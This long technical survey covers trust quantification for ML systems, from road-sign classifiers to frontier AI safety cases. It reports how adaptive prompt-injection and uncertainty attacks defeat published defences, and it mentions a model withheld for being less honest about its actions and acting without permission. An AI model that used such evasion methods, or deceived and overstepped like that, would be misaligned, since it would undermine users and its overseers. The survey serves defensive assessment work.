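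The absolute values are less reliable. Ouattara and colleagues report a belief of around 0.65 and a disbelief of around 0.35 for the corrected MNIST network, but even a perfect classifier would score about the same. MNIST has 10,000 test images, roughly 1,000 for each digit, so a perfect classifier would give the digit 3 a probability of 1 for about 1,000 images and 0 for the other 9,000. The midpoints of 0.95 and 0.05 give expected counts of 950 threes in the top cluster and 450 in the bottom one, but the true counts are 1,000 and 0. The result is 1,000 units of positive evidence and 500 of negative evidence, which gives a belief of about 0.67, a disbelief of 0.33 and an uncertainty of 0.001.

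Most of the reported disbelief on MNIST therefore probably comes from the midpoints. Representing each cluster by its average probability, which Ouattara and colleagues mention as an option, would remove this error. For the uncorrected network on CIFAR-10, they report a belief of 0.48 and a disbelief of 0.58, which can't belong to the same opinion because they add up to more than 1.

The uncertainty, u, is also hard to interpret. It is 0.02 if 95 of 100 predictions in the top cluster are right, but 0.29 if 5 of 100 cases in the bottom cluster belong to the class, even though the calibration is just as good and the sample just as large. Ouattara and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty should depend only on the amount of data and leave this change to future work.

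Their study concerns the calibration of a classifier's probabilities on ordinary test images. It involved no attacks or countermeasures, and nobody compared the resulting opinions with later outcomes. An assessor could use the method to summarise how far to rely on a classifier's stated confidence, but not to check an opinion that no attack took place.

### Tuning a detector's opinions

Hermann and colleagues come closer to the problem of countermeasures in their November 2025 study of a misbehaviour detector, *Hyperparameter Optimization-Based Trust Quantification for Misbehavior Detection Systems*. According to the abstract published by Ulm University, an automated search for the best settings significantly improved all three versions of the detector. The version that also converted its output into an opinion did best, with a gain of over 13% in F1 score. The abstract doesn't specify whether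 this gain is relative or in percentage points.

This result shows better detection, but the abstract gives no calibration results. An F1 score can't replace them because it depends only on which side of a threshold each opinion falls. In the table of 100 images, a car that rejects every image with P below 0.5 has an F1 score of 0.56 for detecting manipulation. If its probabilities changed from 0.90, 0.60 and 0.20 to 0.99, 0.51 and 0.01, the car would reject the same images and keep the same F1 score, but its ECE would rise from 0.04 to 0.11.

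Researchers could instead search for the settings with the lowest Brier score, which would reward accurate probabilities as well as good decisions. Either way, they have to test the chosen settings on data not used in the search, or the settings may fit the peculiarities of one simulation. Hermann and colleagues say that existing datasets lacked separate training, validation and test sets, and *VeReMi NextGen* supplies them.

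### Over-trust and under-trust by users

Even a well-calibrated opinion prevents harm only if it influences the person who relies on the system. Liebherr and colleagues write that people who over-trust an AI system neglect to supervise it, while those who under-trust it may micromanage it. They cite research in which users reacted more strongly to a fall in reliability than to an improvement, and false alarms damaged trust more than misses did. That is a problem for the image detector, because 85% of its alarms are false when 1 image in 100 is manipulated. Drivers who saw every alarm might come to distrust the detector even if it performed as well as it did in testing.

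In the September 2026 study of *CRiDiT*, the testbed for comparing trust with trustworthiness, 15 participants each used a chatbot in one session for tasks in hiring, finance or law, for a total of 144 recorded steps. The estimate of a participant's trust came mainly from whether they accepted each answer, and less from ratings. Observers estimated the system's trustworthiness by recording good and bad events and judging their severity. Some bad events were flaws the observers had secretly introduced.

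The testbed counts a step as over-trust if the participant's score exceeds the system's by more than a threshold, which is 0.06 to 0.08 depending on the task. It counts a step as under-trust if the participant's score is lower by more than the threshold. Of the 144 steps, 55 showed over-trust, 48 showed under-trust, and 41 had scores that roughly matched.

These counts partly reflect the design. All 15 sessions began in under-trust because the system started with a score of 0.925, taken from a general benchmark for language models, while the participants' initial scores averaged 0.658. Timing also created gaps, because when observers introduced a flaw, the system's score fell before the participant had seen the answer. In one session, this produced a gap of 0.384, which shrank to 0.158 once the participant rated the answer.

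The participant's trust score did not change after 16 of 25 drops in the system's score. A standard warning to check the output also had little effect and left the trust score unchanged in 21 of 26 steps of over-trust. Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust. But this is almost automatic, because the observers count a correction as evidence in the system's favour, so the gap can close without the participant becoming more careful.

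*CRiDiT* shows only that this kind of tracking is plausible. Nobody measured how often the chatbot's answers were correct, so a gap between the two scores may come from the observers' judgement as much as from the participant's. *CRiDiT* acknowledges this and proposes testing an automated version against known faults. It also suggests tasks in which participants choose between options of known quality, so that a poor choice clearly reflects their judgement.

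For the road-sign classifier, testers could use a driving simulator and record how often drivers intervene when the car misreads a sign and when it reads one correctly. Drivers who let most misreadings pass trust the car too much, and drivers who often override correct readings trust it too little. Testers could show the trust opinion to only half of the drivers to find out whether it reduces either kind of mistake.

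## Attackers who adapt to the countermeasures

The overall detection rate in a calibration test depends on how often the testers used each kind of attack. Once the system is in use, attackers make that choice, and an informed attacker will concentrate on the kind that is detected least often. The testers may therefore predict the wrong overall rate even if they measured the rate for each kind correctly.

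Attackers who change their methods cause a distribution shift, which means that later cases differ from the test cases. Fog and worn cameras also cause one, but an attacker seeks out the images that a detector handles worst and can invent attacks that nobody has tested. Calibration on past attacks therefore supports a prediction only while attackers keep doing what they did before.

### The detector example with an informed attacker

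Suppose an attacker learns how the car's image detector works and finds manipulations that reduce its detection rate from 90% to 20%. The false-alarm rate is still 5%, and 1 image in 100 is still manipulated. For 10,000 images, the expected results are:

| | Detection rate of 90% | Detection rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated images flagged | 90 | 20 |
| Manipulated images missed | 10 | 80 |
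| Clean images passed | 9,405 | 9,405 |
| Probability of manipulation after an alarm | 15% | 3.9% |
| Probability of manipulation after silence | 0.11% | 0.84% |
| Opinion about Claim I after silence | (0.89, 0, 0.11) | (0.16, 0, 0.84) |

The probability of manipulation was 1% before the detector ran, and the absence of an alarm now hardly lowers it. The car will still keep reporting (0.89, 0, 0.11) until somebody retests the detector. The change is hard to notice from the readings, because the share of images that raise an alarm falls only from 5.85% to 5.15%.

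The attacker can also manipulate images more often. If 1 image in 10 is manipulated, an image that raises no alarm still has an 8.6% probability of being manipulated, about 80 times the car's original estimate.

If the detection rate falls below the false-alarm rate, an alarm lowers the probability of manipulation and silence raises it. This happens at a detection rate of 1%, where silence raises the probability slightly.

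### Retests of published defences

Researchers first saw defences fail against adaptive attackers in work on image classifiers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes three rounds of retests. Attackers who knew about the defences evaded all ten detection methods in one round, seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference in another, and all thirteen defences in a third.

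Retests of language models have given similar results. Many concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) retested eight defences on two small models that could use tools. The attackers had full access to the models and defences, and succeeded more than half the time against every defence. The original attacks had succeeded only 9% of the time against one of the models when it had no defence.

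Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Four of the defences were stand-alone detectors, and automated attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against three of these and 71% against the fourth.

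*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested the Gemini models without the additional safeguards in the public product. A set of old attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 but only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks. Adapted attacks were still highly effective in one scenario.

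| Defence | Measure | Old attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on known injections (Zhan and colleagues) | Attacks detected | 61% | 1% or 10%, depending on the model |
| Repeating the user's request after untrusted text (Nasr and colleagues) | Attacks that succeed | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained on attack examples (Nasr and colleagues) | Attacks that succeed | 2% | 96% |
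| Gemini 2.5's training (Shi and colleagues) | Attacks that succeed | 18% | 94.6% in one scenario |

The two Gemini figures come from different test sets, so they are only roughly comparable. In another scenario, the best adapted attack succeeded 53.6% of the time against the trained model, compared with 99.8% against Gemini 2.0, so the training did help.

An assessor can't use an attack success rate as a detector's miss rate. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and, when they attacked detectors, feedback after each attempt. The results show that a determined attacker can get past the countermeasures, but not how often real attackers will. Attacks may still be cheap. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 on a highly successful one against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

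Keeping a defence secret gave little protection in the one case where Nasr and colleagues measured it. Their automated attack succeeded against a defence called MELON 76% of the time without details of how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with them. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence for language models that look up documents before they answer. Its detectors used fixed, published thresholds, and an attacker who had read the specification defeated it.

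Countermeasures against poisoned training data matter for Claim M, "the model was not tampered with", and their test record is also weak. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. They also reran some of the defences against five existing attacks. On ImageNet-1K, a large photograph collection, only Metasift kept attack success at or below 1% while keeping accuracy at roughly 66% to 80%. The other defences either left the backdoor working or badly reduced the classifier's accuracy. The attacks were not tailored to each defence, so even Metasift may fail against an attacker who has studied it.

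### Attacks on the estimate

An attacker can also change how certain a classifier appears without changing its answer. *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, by Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, describes attacks that lower or raise the stated uncertainty. Lowering it gets an input past a system that would otherwise have sent it to a person for checking, while raising it floods human reviewers with inputs to check. Opinions based on a classifier's own confidence, including those from evidential deep learning, are directly exposed to both attacks.

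Ledda and colleagues found that adversarial training narrows the range of uncertainty an attacker can produce. The cost is a less confident model. In their analysis of a classifier with two classes, ideal adversarial training leads to the stated probability

α = z − β(2z − 1)

where z is the true probability of a class and β is the largest change in the stated probability that an attacker can cause. If z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the model states 0.82. It is therefore underconfident even when nobody attacks it.

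#### Compromised reports

An attacker who uses manipulated images has good reason to also take over the component that reports the detector's results, so compromised components may be rare among all cars but common among attacked ones. Suppose half of all attacks on the road-sign classifier include a compromised component that always reports silence. The effective detection rate then falls from 90% to 45%, and the probability of manipulation after silence rises from 0.11% to 0.58%. An assessor who used the rate of compromised components among all cars would underestimate this probability.

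#### Withheld evidence

Someone who chooses which results to report can raise belief and keep uncertainty low. Suppose a detector catches 50 of 100 manipulated images, and its supplier reports all 50 successes but only 10 of the failures. With W = 2, the opinion about the detection rate is (0.81, 0.16, 0.03). If the assessor had agreed on the list of 100 tests beforehand, each missing result could count as a failure, which would give (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). This rule also penalizes a supplier who loses results by accident.

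The car could treat a missing detector report as an alarm. That would stop an attacker from hiding alarms by blocking reports, but the attacker could then make the classifier unusable by blocking every report.

### Explanations written to keep users' trust

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested whether a persuasive explanation can keep people trusting a wrong answer. Each of 205 participants saw 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong, and a language model had written an explanation supporting each one. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for each rating.

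| Main reason for the rating | Average trust in right answers | Average trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| The participant's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |

The difference in the first row is not statistically significant, and participants named the explanation as their reason in about 65% of ratings. But the comparison probably exaggerates how completely the explanations worked, because participants who recognised a wrong answer would tend to name their own knowledge as the reason, which removes that rating from the first row. In a regression across all ratings, trust in right answers was 0.37 points higher than trust in wrong ones, which is still a small gap.

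Explanations were most effective where people found the answers hard to check. On easy questions, participants' average trust rating was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They also did so in biology and medicine, where wrong answers averaged 5.10 and right ones 4.76. The most persuasive explanations tended to resemble expert writing, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone.

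The participants rated their trust instead of making decisions with consequences, and they were not professionals working in their own field. Even so, an assessor should not count a fluent explanation as evidence for the target claim. Fan and colleagues suggest checking every citation and figure before the user sees it, but they did not test this or any other defence.

An attacker can also wait until a system has earned trust. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, simulated people who adjust their reliance on an AI after each result. A few well-timed attacks could do more damage than frequent ones, because people stopped relying on the AI when it erred often. In the 2026 experiment, trust in an answer changed by only about 0.01 points depending on whether the previous answer was right, which gives this idea limited support.

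Opinions based on counts have the same weakness. With W = 2 and a base rate of 0.5, a source with 98 correct reports and no false ones has a projected probability of 0.99. One false report lowers this only to 0.98, however much harm that report does.

### Responses and their costs

#### Separate opinions for different attackers

Instead of a single opinion, an assessor can give one for each type of attacker. For the image detector, with invented detection rates and 1 image in 100 manipulated, the report might read:

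| Attacker | Detection rate | Opinion about Claim I after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses known attacks | 90% | (0.89, 0, 0.11) |
| Can try out images on the detector | 60% | (0.58, 0, 0.42) |
| Knows how the detector works | 20% | (0.16, 0, 0.84) |

Each row needs its own tests, and somebody still has to decide which attacker to plan for. That choice may become outdated, because a detector's design can leak or an attacker can buy a car and experiment on it.

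#### Worst-case detection rates

The detector that misses 3% of familiar attacks and 73% of a newer kind has an average detection rate of 90%, but its worst rate is 27%. When the detector raises no alarm, using the worst rate changes the opinion from (0.89, 0, 0.11) to (0.23, 0, 0.77). The attacker can no longer make the estimate too optimistic by switching between the tested kinds of attack. However, the opinion then contains little belief even if the detector works well against most attacks.

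Small tests also make the worst rate look worse than it is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of each of 15 kinds of attack, and testers try 20 images of each. In nearly half of such tests, the detector will by chance catch 75% or less of at least one kind. Testers should therefore retest the lowest-scoring kind with new images before using its rate.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Opinion Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, Alim, Zhao and colleagues (2019) apply worst-case reasoning to subjective logic. Their method infers unknown opinions from evidence that may be false or conflicting, and they train it against the most damaging evidence. According to the abstract, it had the lowest error of the methods they compared. They did not apply it to countermeasures.

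#### A floor on uncertainty

Even the worst rate covers only attacks that somebody has tried. To allow for untried attacks, an assessor can set a minimum uncertainty that more tests of the same kind cannot reduce. If the minimum is 0.3, the assessor multiplies belief and disbelief about the detection rate by 0.7 and moves the rest to uncertainty. For 900 detections in 1,000, the opinion changes from (0.898, 0.100, 0.002) to (0.629, 0.070, 0.301). If the base rate is the false-alarm rate of 0.05, as before, the opinion about Claim I after silence becomes (0.62, 0, 0.38).

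The floor should apply to the detection rate, not directly to Claim I, because Claim I's base rate of 0.99 would turn almost all the added uncertainty back into projected probability.

No test can establish the right size for the floor, but the retests give a rough indication. Nasr and colleagues defeated all 12 defences they attacked. Counting these as 12 unfavourable observations gives a projected probability of 0.07 that a new defence would withstand an informed attacker. This suggests a floor closer to 0.9 than to 0.3 for such attackers. However, the sample is a poor match for an image detector, because all 12 defences protect language models and some share a design.

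A mathematical guarantee can justify a lower floor for the attacks it covers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that certified defences can prove that no change below a certain size alters the classifier's answer. But that size is typically so small that larger changes can still be invisible to people, and the defences require a lot of computation.

#### Independent evidence

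*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that evading several detectors that work by different mechanisms is strictly harder than evading a stronger version of a single detector. That is plausible but not guaranteed when the detectors examine the same input. Nasr and colleagues still evaded detection when several detectors were combined, while Zhan and colleagues did not test combinations.

Evidence is more useful when an attacker can't change it by altering the input. The car could compare the classifier's answer with a digital map that lists the signs at each junction. A sticker on a stop sign would not affect the map, although roadworks could make the map wrong. Each extra check also adds false alarms. If two checks each have a false-alarm rate of 5% and their errors are independent, a rule that rejects an image when either check raises an alarm rejects 9.75% of clean images.

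#### Scheduled retests

Google DeepMind runs adaptive attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Old attacks are still worth keeping in the test, because Shi and colleagues found that they did better than adapted attacks in eight of 24 combinations of defence and attack method.

Retests are necessary at fixed intervals and whenever the model or a countermeasure changes. For example, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the monitorability of reasoning had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning therefore provides weaker evidence of safety when it raises no alarm.

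Good retests need people as well as programs, which makes them expensive. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the scenarios, the participants together succeeded in every case and the automated search in 69%. A retest without a successful attack shows only that these attackers failed with the time and knowledge they had. The retest's report should state how much they had of each, because an afternoon of failed attacks justifies much less confidence in the countermeasure than a month of them.

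## Deciding whether the trust is enough

A trust opinion can inform two decisions. A moving car has a fraction of a second to decide whether to rely on one output, such as the classifier's reading of a road sign. Before that, the manufacturer has to decide whether to release the classifier at all. People make the release decision over weeks, and it covers every later output. A manufacturer may reasonably release a classifier even if many of its outputs don't reach the trust needed to rely on them, as long as the car detects those cases and can operate without those outputs.

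### Actual and required trustworthiness levels

For single outputs, 5GAA's 2025 framework compares an actual trustworthiness level with a required one. The actual level is a trust opinion that the car forms from current evidence. Engineers set the required level during design as a minimum belief, a maximum disbelief and a maximum uncertainty. The car relies on the data only if the opinion meets all three thresholds. The comparison doesn't use the opinion's base rate, so an optimistic base rate can't directly change the result.

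In the worked example of emergency braking, a car brakes hard and broadcasts a warning with its position, and the car behind has to decide whether to brake automatically in response. Engineers derive the thresholds from a threat analysis, the kind of risk assessment that Hermann and colleagues used to weight controls.

The minimum belief rises with the most serious relevant risk:

minimum belief = B + risk level × (1 − B) / 5

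B is a baseline that the manufacturer chooses, and the risk level runs from 0 to 4. In the example, the most serious risk is that someone fools the car's sensors, which has the middle level, 2. With B = 0.2, the minimum belief is 0.2 + 2 × 0.16 = 0.52. Even the highest risk level would require a belief of only 0.84.

The maximum disbelief falls as the possible damage grows. Manipulated sensor data have an impact of 1 on safety, 0.5 on finances, 0.75 on operation and 0 on privacy. The engineers weight these four categories at 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0, so the total impact is 0.825. The maximum disbelief is 1 − 0.825 = 0.175.

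The maximum uncertainty depends on how much assurance the function needs and how well the car can detect an incident. The maximum can be higher for a car with good detectors because the car might catch its own mistake. Engineers look up an acceptance level from 1 to 5 in a table and divide it by 5 to get the maximum uncertainty. The example function needs high assurance and has no incident detection, so its acceptance level is 2 and its maximum uncertainty is 0.4.

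5GAA also shows how to derive thresholds from a hazard analysis, though it describes this use as experimental. A hazard analysis covers malfunctions instead of attacks. If a missing warning could cause a fatal crash that the driver couldn't prevent, the maximum disbelief is 0, so any negative evidence rules out reliance.

### Five scenarios for emergency braking

The receiving car has three pieces of direct evidence about the position sensor in the car ahead: transmission errors, the resilience of the connection, and whether the software runs in isolation. If all three are positive, the usual formula with W = 2 gives (0.6, 0, 0.4). If one is negative, it gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.4).

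The car ahead also vouches for its own sensor with (1, 0, 0). The receiving car has one positive check of that car's software, so its trust in the other car is (0.33, 0, 0.67), with a projected probability of 0.67. Discounting the report by this figure gives about (0.67, 0, 0.33). Cumulative fusion with the direct evidence then produces the actual level for the first two scenarios. 5GAA compares five scenarios with the required level of (0.52, 0.175, 0.4):

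| Scenario | Positive direct evidence | Software check of the other car | Actual level | Thresholds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 3 | Passed | (0.66, 0.11, 0.23) | None |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | Passed | (0.77, 0, 0.22) | None |
| 3 | 1 of 3 | Passed | (0.43, 0.20, 0.37) | Belief, disbelief |
| 4 | 0 of 3 | Passed | (0.33, 0.30, 0.37) | Belief, disbelief |
| 5 | 2 of 3 | Failed | (0.20, 0.265, 0.535) | All three |

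A car with a single braking strength would brake in the first two scenarios. In the others, it would ignore the message or only display it to the driver.

The verdicts depend on the operators more than the table suggests. The first two rows use cumulative fusion, but the last three match a plain average of the opinions. With cumulative fusion, Scenario 3 would be (0.56, 0.22, 0.22) and miss only the disbelief threshold. Scenario 5 also uses a different discounting rule, which reverses distrusted reports. Under the operators of Scenario 1, its opinion would be (0.50, 0.17, 0.33). The car would then reject the other vehicle's data by a margin of only 0.02 in belief, even though that vehicle had failed its software check. Scenario 1 would have the same opinion, and therefore fail, if the car discounted by belief instead of projected probability.

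The choice of thresholds is also open to question. 5GAA derived the thresholds (0.52, 0.175, 0.4) for the receiving car's own sensors but applies them to a position sent by another car. Scenario 3 would pass 5GAA's thresholds for messages from other cars, (0.4, 0.70, 0.6), but so would the opinion (0.4, 0.6, 0), in which the evidence against the claim outweighs the evidence for it. 5GAA justifies the lenient disbelief threshold by saying that the car relies mainly on its own sensors, which limits the damage from a false message. That is reasonable if the message is only displayed on the dashboard, but less so if it can trigger the brakes.

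### Why one threshold is not enough

A single threshold on projected probability would be simpler than three thresholds, but it can't separate a bad record from no record. Suppose an assessor gives two image detectors a base rate of 0.7 for the claim that they flag a manipulated image. One has flagged 700 of 1,000 test images, and nobody has tested the other:

| Detector | Opinion (b, d, u) | Projected probability |
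|---|---|---|
| Tested, flagged 700 of 1,000 | (0.699, 0.299, 0.002) | 0.70 |
| Untested | (0, 0, 1) | 0.70 |

Any threshold on P accepts both detectors or rejects both. The three thresholds from the braking example also reject both, but for different reasons. The tested detector has too much disbelief, so its developers need to improve it. The untested one has too little belief and too much uncertainty, so its developers need to test it first.

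The earlier opinion about the road-sign classifier's target claim, (0.67, 0.25, 0.08), would meet the thresholds for belief and uncertainty but not the one for disbelief, so the developers would first have to reduce the risk of poisoned training data.

#### A threshold from costs

The case for a single threshold comes from decision theory. Let L be the cost of relying on a claim that turns out to be false, and R the cost of refusing to rely on a true one. Relying has an expected cost of (1 − P) × L, and refusing has an expected cost of P × R. Relying is cheaper if

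P > L / (L + R)

Only the ratio of the costs matters:

| Wrong reliance costs, compared with wrong refusal | Minimum projected probability |
|---|---|
| A quarter as much | 0.20 |
| The same | 0.50 |
| 4 times as much | 0.80 |
| 20 times as much | 0.95 |

By this measure, the required level in the braking example is quite lenient. With a base rate of 0.5, an opinion can meet all three thresholds with a projected probability as low as 0.67. That makes sense only if wrong reliance is no more than about twice as harmful as wrong refusal. If it were 20 times as harmful, the car should ignore the message even in Scenario 2, where P is 0.88.

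But a car that ignores a true warning may crash into the car ahead. If that is four times as bad as braking for no reason, the minimum falls to 0.20 and the car should brake in all five scenarios. None of 5GAA's three formulas has a separate term for the harm of ignoring true data. The cost-based threshold has one, but someone has to rate crashes and needless braking on the same scale, and the verdict again depends on the base rate, through P.

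#### When uncertainty changes the decision

If the car must immediately choose between relying and refusing, it is correct for the cost formula to give the same result for both detectors. Uncertainty matters when there is time to learn more. Ten more successes would raise the untested detector's projected probability from 0.70 to 0.95, but the tested detector's only to 0.703. If the minimum is 0.80, testing is therefore worthwhile for the untested detector but almost pointless for the tested one.

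The same reasoning gives a rule for a single image. Suppose wrong reliance has a loss of 4, wrong refusal a loss of 1, and a check that always reveals the truth a loss of 0.2. The car should rely on the sign without checking if (1 − P) × 4 is below 0.2, that is, if P is above 0.95. It should refuse without checking if P is below 0.2. Between these limits, checking has the lowest expected loss. Real checks make mistakes, so the range in which they are worth using is narrower.

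### When trust falls short

The car can use a fallback that doesn't depend on the doubtful output. For a road sign, this might mean using the digital map or slowing down. The fallback must also be safe, because an attacker may want to trigger it. If the car stops whenever its trust in a sign reading is too low, an attacker could block a motorway by putting a sticker on a sign.

A fallback can also be partial. 5GAA's white paper describes a car that brakes at up to 8 m/s² for the most trusted data, 4 m/s² for less trusted data, and 2 m/s² in Scenario 3, which narrowly fails the thresholds. In Scenario 4 the car only notifies the driver, and in Scenario 5 it doesn't have to use the message. The white paper assigns the strongest braking to Scenario 1 and 4 m/s² to Scenario 2, but these two are probably swapped, because Scenario 2 has more belief and no disbelief. Partial fallbacks fit the cost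 formula, since gentle braking does less harm if the warning is false and so needs less trust.

Gathering evidence and falling back can happen at the same time. In one of 5GAA's examples, the car slows down until its own sensors have confirmed the position. AI developers can do something similar over a longer period. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Meanwhile, it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards.

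Asking a person takes time and requires a default for when no answer comes. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity by default if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. Half an hour is acceptable for a training run but too long for emergency braking, where the driver may have only a second.

### Questions the framework leaves open

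5GAA lists several unsolved problems. The result depends on how finely a claim is divided, but it is unclear how finely to divide it. Nobody has an exact method for choosing W or for expressing how reliable a single piece of evidence is. One security control can also weaken another. For example, tracing a program's operations to detect tampering may open a route for attack. The opinions need some way to reflect this.

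How to compare the two levels is also unresolved. The actual level comes from evidence about controls and the required level from ratings of risk, so a belief of 0.52 may not mean the same thing for both. 5GAA suggests expressing both as residual risk, the risk that remains once the controls are working, but doesn't develop a method for doing so. Until a method exists, the thresholds need testing against actual attacks.

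When several cars assess trust together, sharing raw evidence can reveal sensitive information and cause delays. Sharing finished opinions avoids much of this, but two cars may have computed their opinions differently. 5GAA calls for standards on the operators, the impact weights and the baselines, which each manufacturer can currently choose.

### Arguing that a system is fit for release

A release decision covers situations that nobody has observed yet, so it needs reasons as well as measurements. Safety engineers set out these reasons in an assurance argument, commonly called a safety case when it concerns safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes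 them as one way for developers of the most capable AI systems to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

The argument starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the link between them. For the claim that the road-sign classifier is safe enough for public roads, part of the argument might be:

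| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier reads ordinary signs correctly often enough | Results on a test set | The test images include no snow |
| Nobody tampered with the model | Signature check and data screening | Someone may have stolen the signing key |
| The detectors notice manipulated images | Detection rates for each kind of attack | No tester designed an attack for these detectors |
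| The car copes when it can't trust a reading | Trials with the classifier switched off | The fallback map may be out of date |

The last sub-claim links the two decisions because the release argument relies on the thresholds for individual outputs as one of its safeguards.

### Machine-learning metrics as safety evidence

Test results are the most common evidence for such arguments. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, use subjective logic to work out how much a result supports a safety claim. They start from the gap between a system's failure rate on a test set and its failure rate in use. A test result is only as reliable as the test data, which in turn depend on how well the developers described the conditions the system will meet.

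They trained a classifier on German road signs and measured its recall for construction signs, the share of such signs it recognised. A car that misses a construction sign might fail to hand control back to the driver. The classifier recognised 470 of 480, or 98%. With W = 2, this gives the opinion (0.975, 0.021, 0.004). They report a 95% interval from 0.956 to 0.991, but these figures match a 99% interval; the 95% interval is about 0.962 to 0.989.

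Herd and Burton then discount this opinion using a second opinion about the classifier's calibration. They divide the sum of the squared errors, 2.148, by 482 to get a disbelief of 0.004. The uncertainty should be 2/482, also about 0.004, but they print 0.0002. After discounting, they put the lower end of the interval at 0.94 and conclude that a safety assessment should assume a recall of at most 94%. Correcting both the uncertainty and the interval still gives a lower end of about 0.94.

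The final step is to discount the trust estimate according to how completely the test data cover combinations of conditions such as fog, rain and time of day. The lower end of the estimate falls to 0.91 if the data cover 99% of the combinations and to 0.70 if they cover 90%.

The coverage step addresses a real weakness, because high recall in good weather is little evidence of high recall in fog. The calibration step is harder to justify. Recall counts correct labels, and the ten misses already include any wrong labels caused by poor calibration. Discounting for calibration makes the 480 test images count for only about 155, even though each image is as informative as before. Herd and Burton call for more empirical work on how well the resulting distributions capture the actual uncertainty. They also note that they used only a few metrics, that qualitative evidence is hard to convert, and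 that discounting can only add uncertainty, whereas some evidence should reduce it.

### Adding defeaters

Herd and Burton describe an older method by Goodenough and colleagues that scores confidence in an argument as the share of defeaters, or doubts, that reviewers have eliminated. If reviewers have eliminated three out of five, the confidence is 3/5. This does not mean the claim has a 60% probability of being true, and one of the two remaining defeaters could be fatal to it. The score therefore can't be combined with a measured detection rate.

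*Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, aims to close this gap. According to its abstract, it defines defeaters formally and shows how belief, disbelief and uncertainty pass through an argument that contains them.

Suppose the signature check supports the claim "nobody altered the model file after signing" with (0.95, 0, 0.05). A reviewer points out that someone may have stolen the signing key, and investigators put the probability at 0.2. A theft wouldn't prove that anyone altered the file, but it would make a matching signature worthless. Discounting the opinion by 0.8 gives (0.76, 0, 0.24), so the doubt increases the uncertainty. If the investigators later establish that the key is safe, the original opinion applies again.

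An altered file on one of the cars would count directly against the claim, not just weaken the evidence for it, so it would add disbelief.

### Safety cases for training frontier AI

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines that apply this approach to training its most capable models. They state that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

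The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three groups of safeguards:

- Alignment training should make the model act as intended. Developers check the training tasks so that they don't reward cheating, and track whether the model recognises that it is being tested.
- Containment should keep the model inside its test environment. Developers attack that environment with versions of the model still in training, and store records of its activity where nobody can edit them.
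- Monitoring should detect harmful actions as they happen, alert a person on call, and automatically pause the run.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, adds that the guidelines call for recorded dissents, approval by senior leaders and an account of the remaining risk. The dissents could serve as defeaters, since a dissenter must state how the run might go wrong.

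Some of the safeguards use numbers, such as blocking thresholds for how often a model recognises a test. But neither summary mentions a figure for overall confidence in the safety case, or a rule for combining the three groups of safeguards into such a figure.

OpenAI also states its standard for release in words rather than numbers. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deploying a system with High capability, the lower of its two danger levels. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remained the foundation of its approach. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases as a process and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from internal use to public release. Reviewers judge whether the combined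 protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

A standard stated in words rather than numbers can still stop a release. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to press reports recounted by thezvi.

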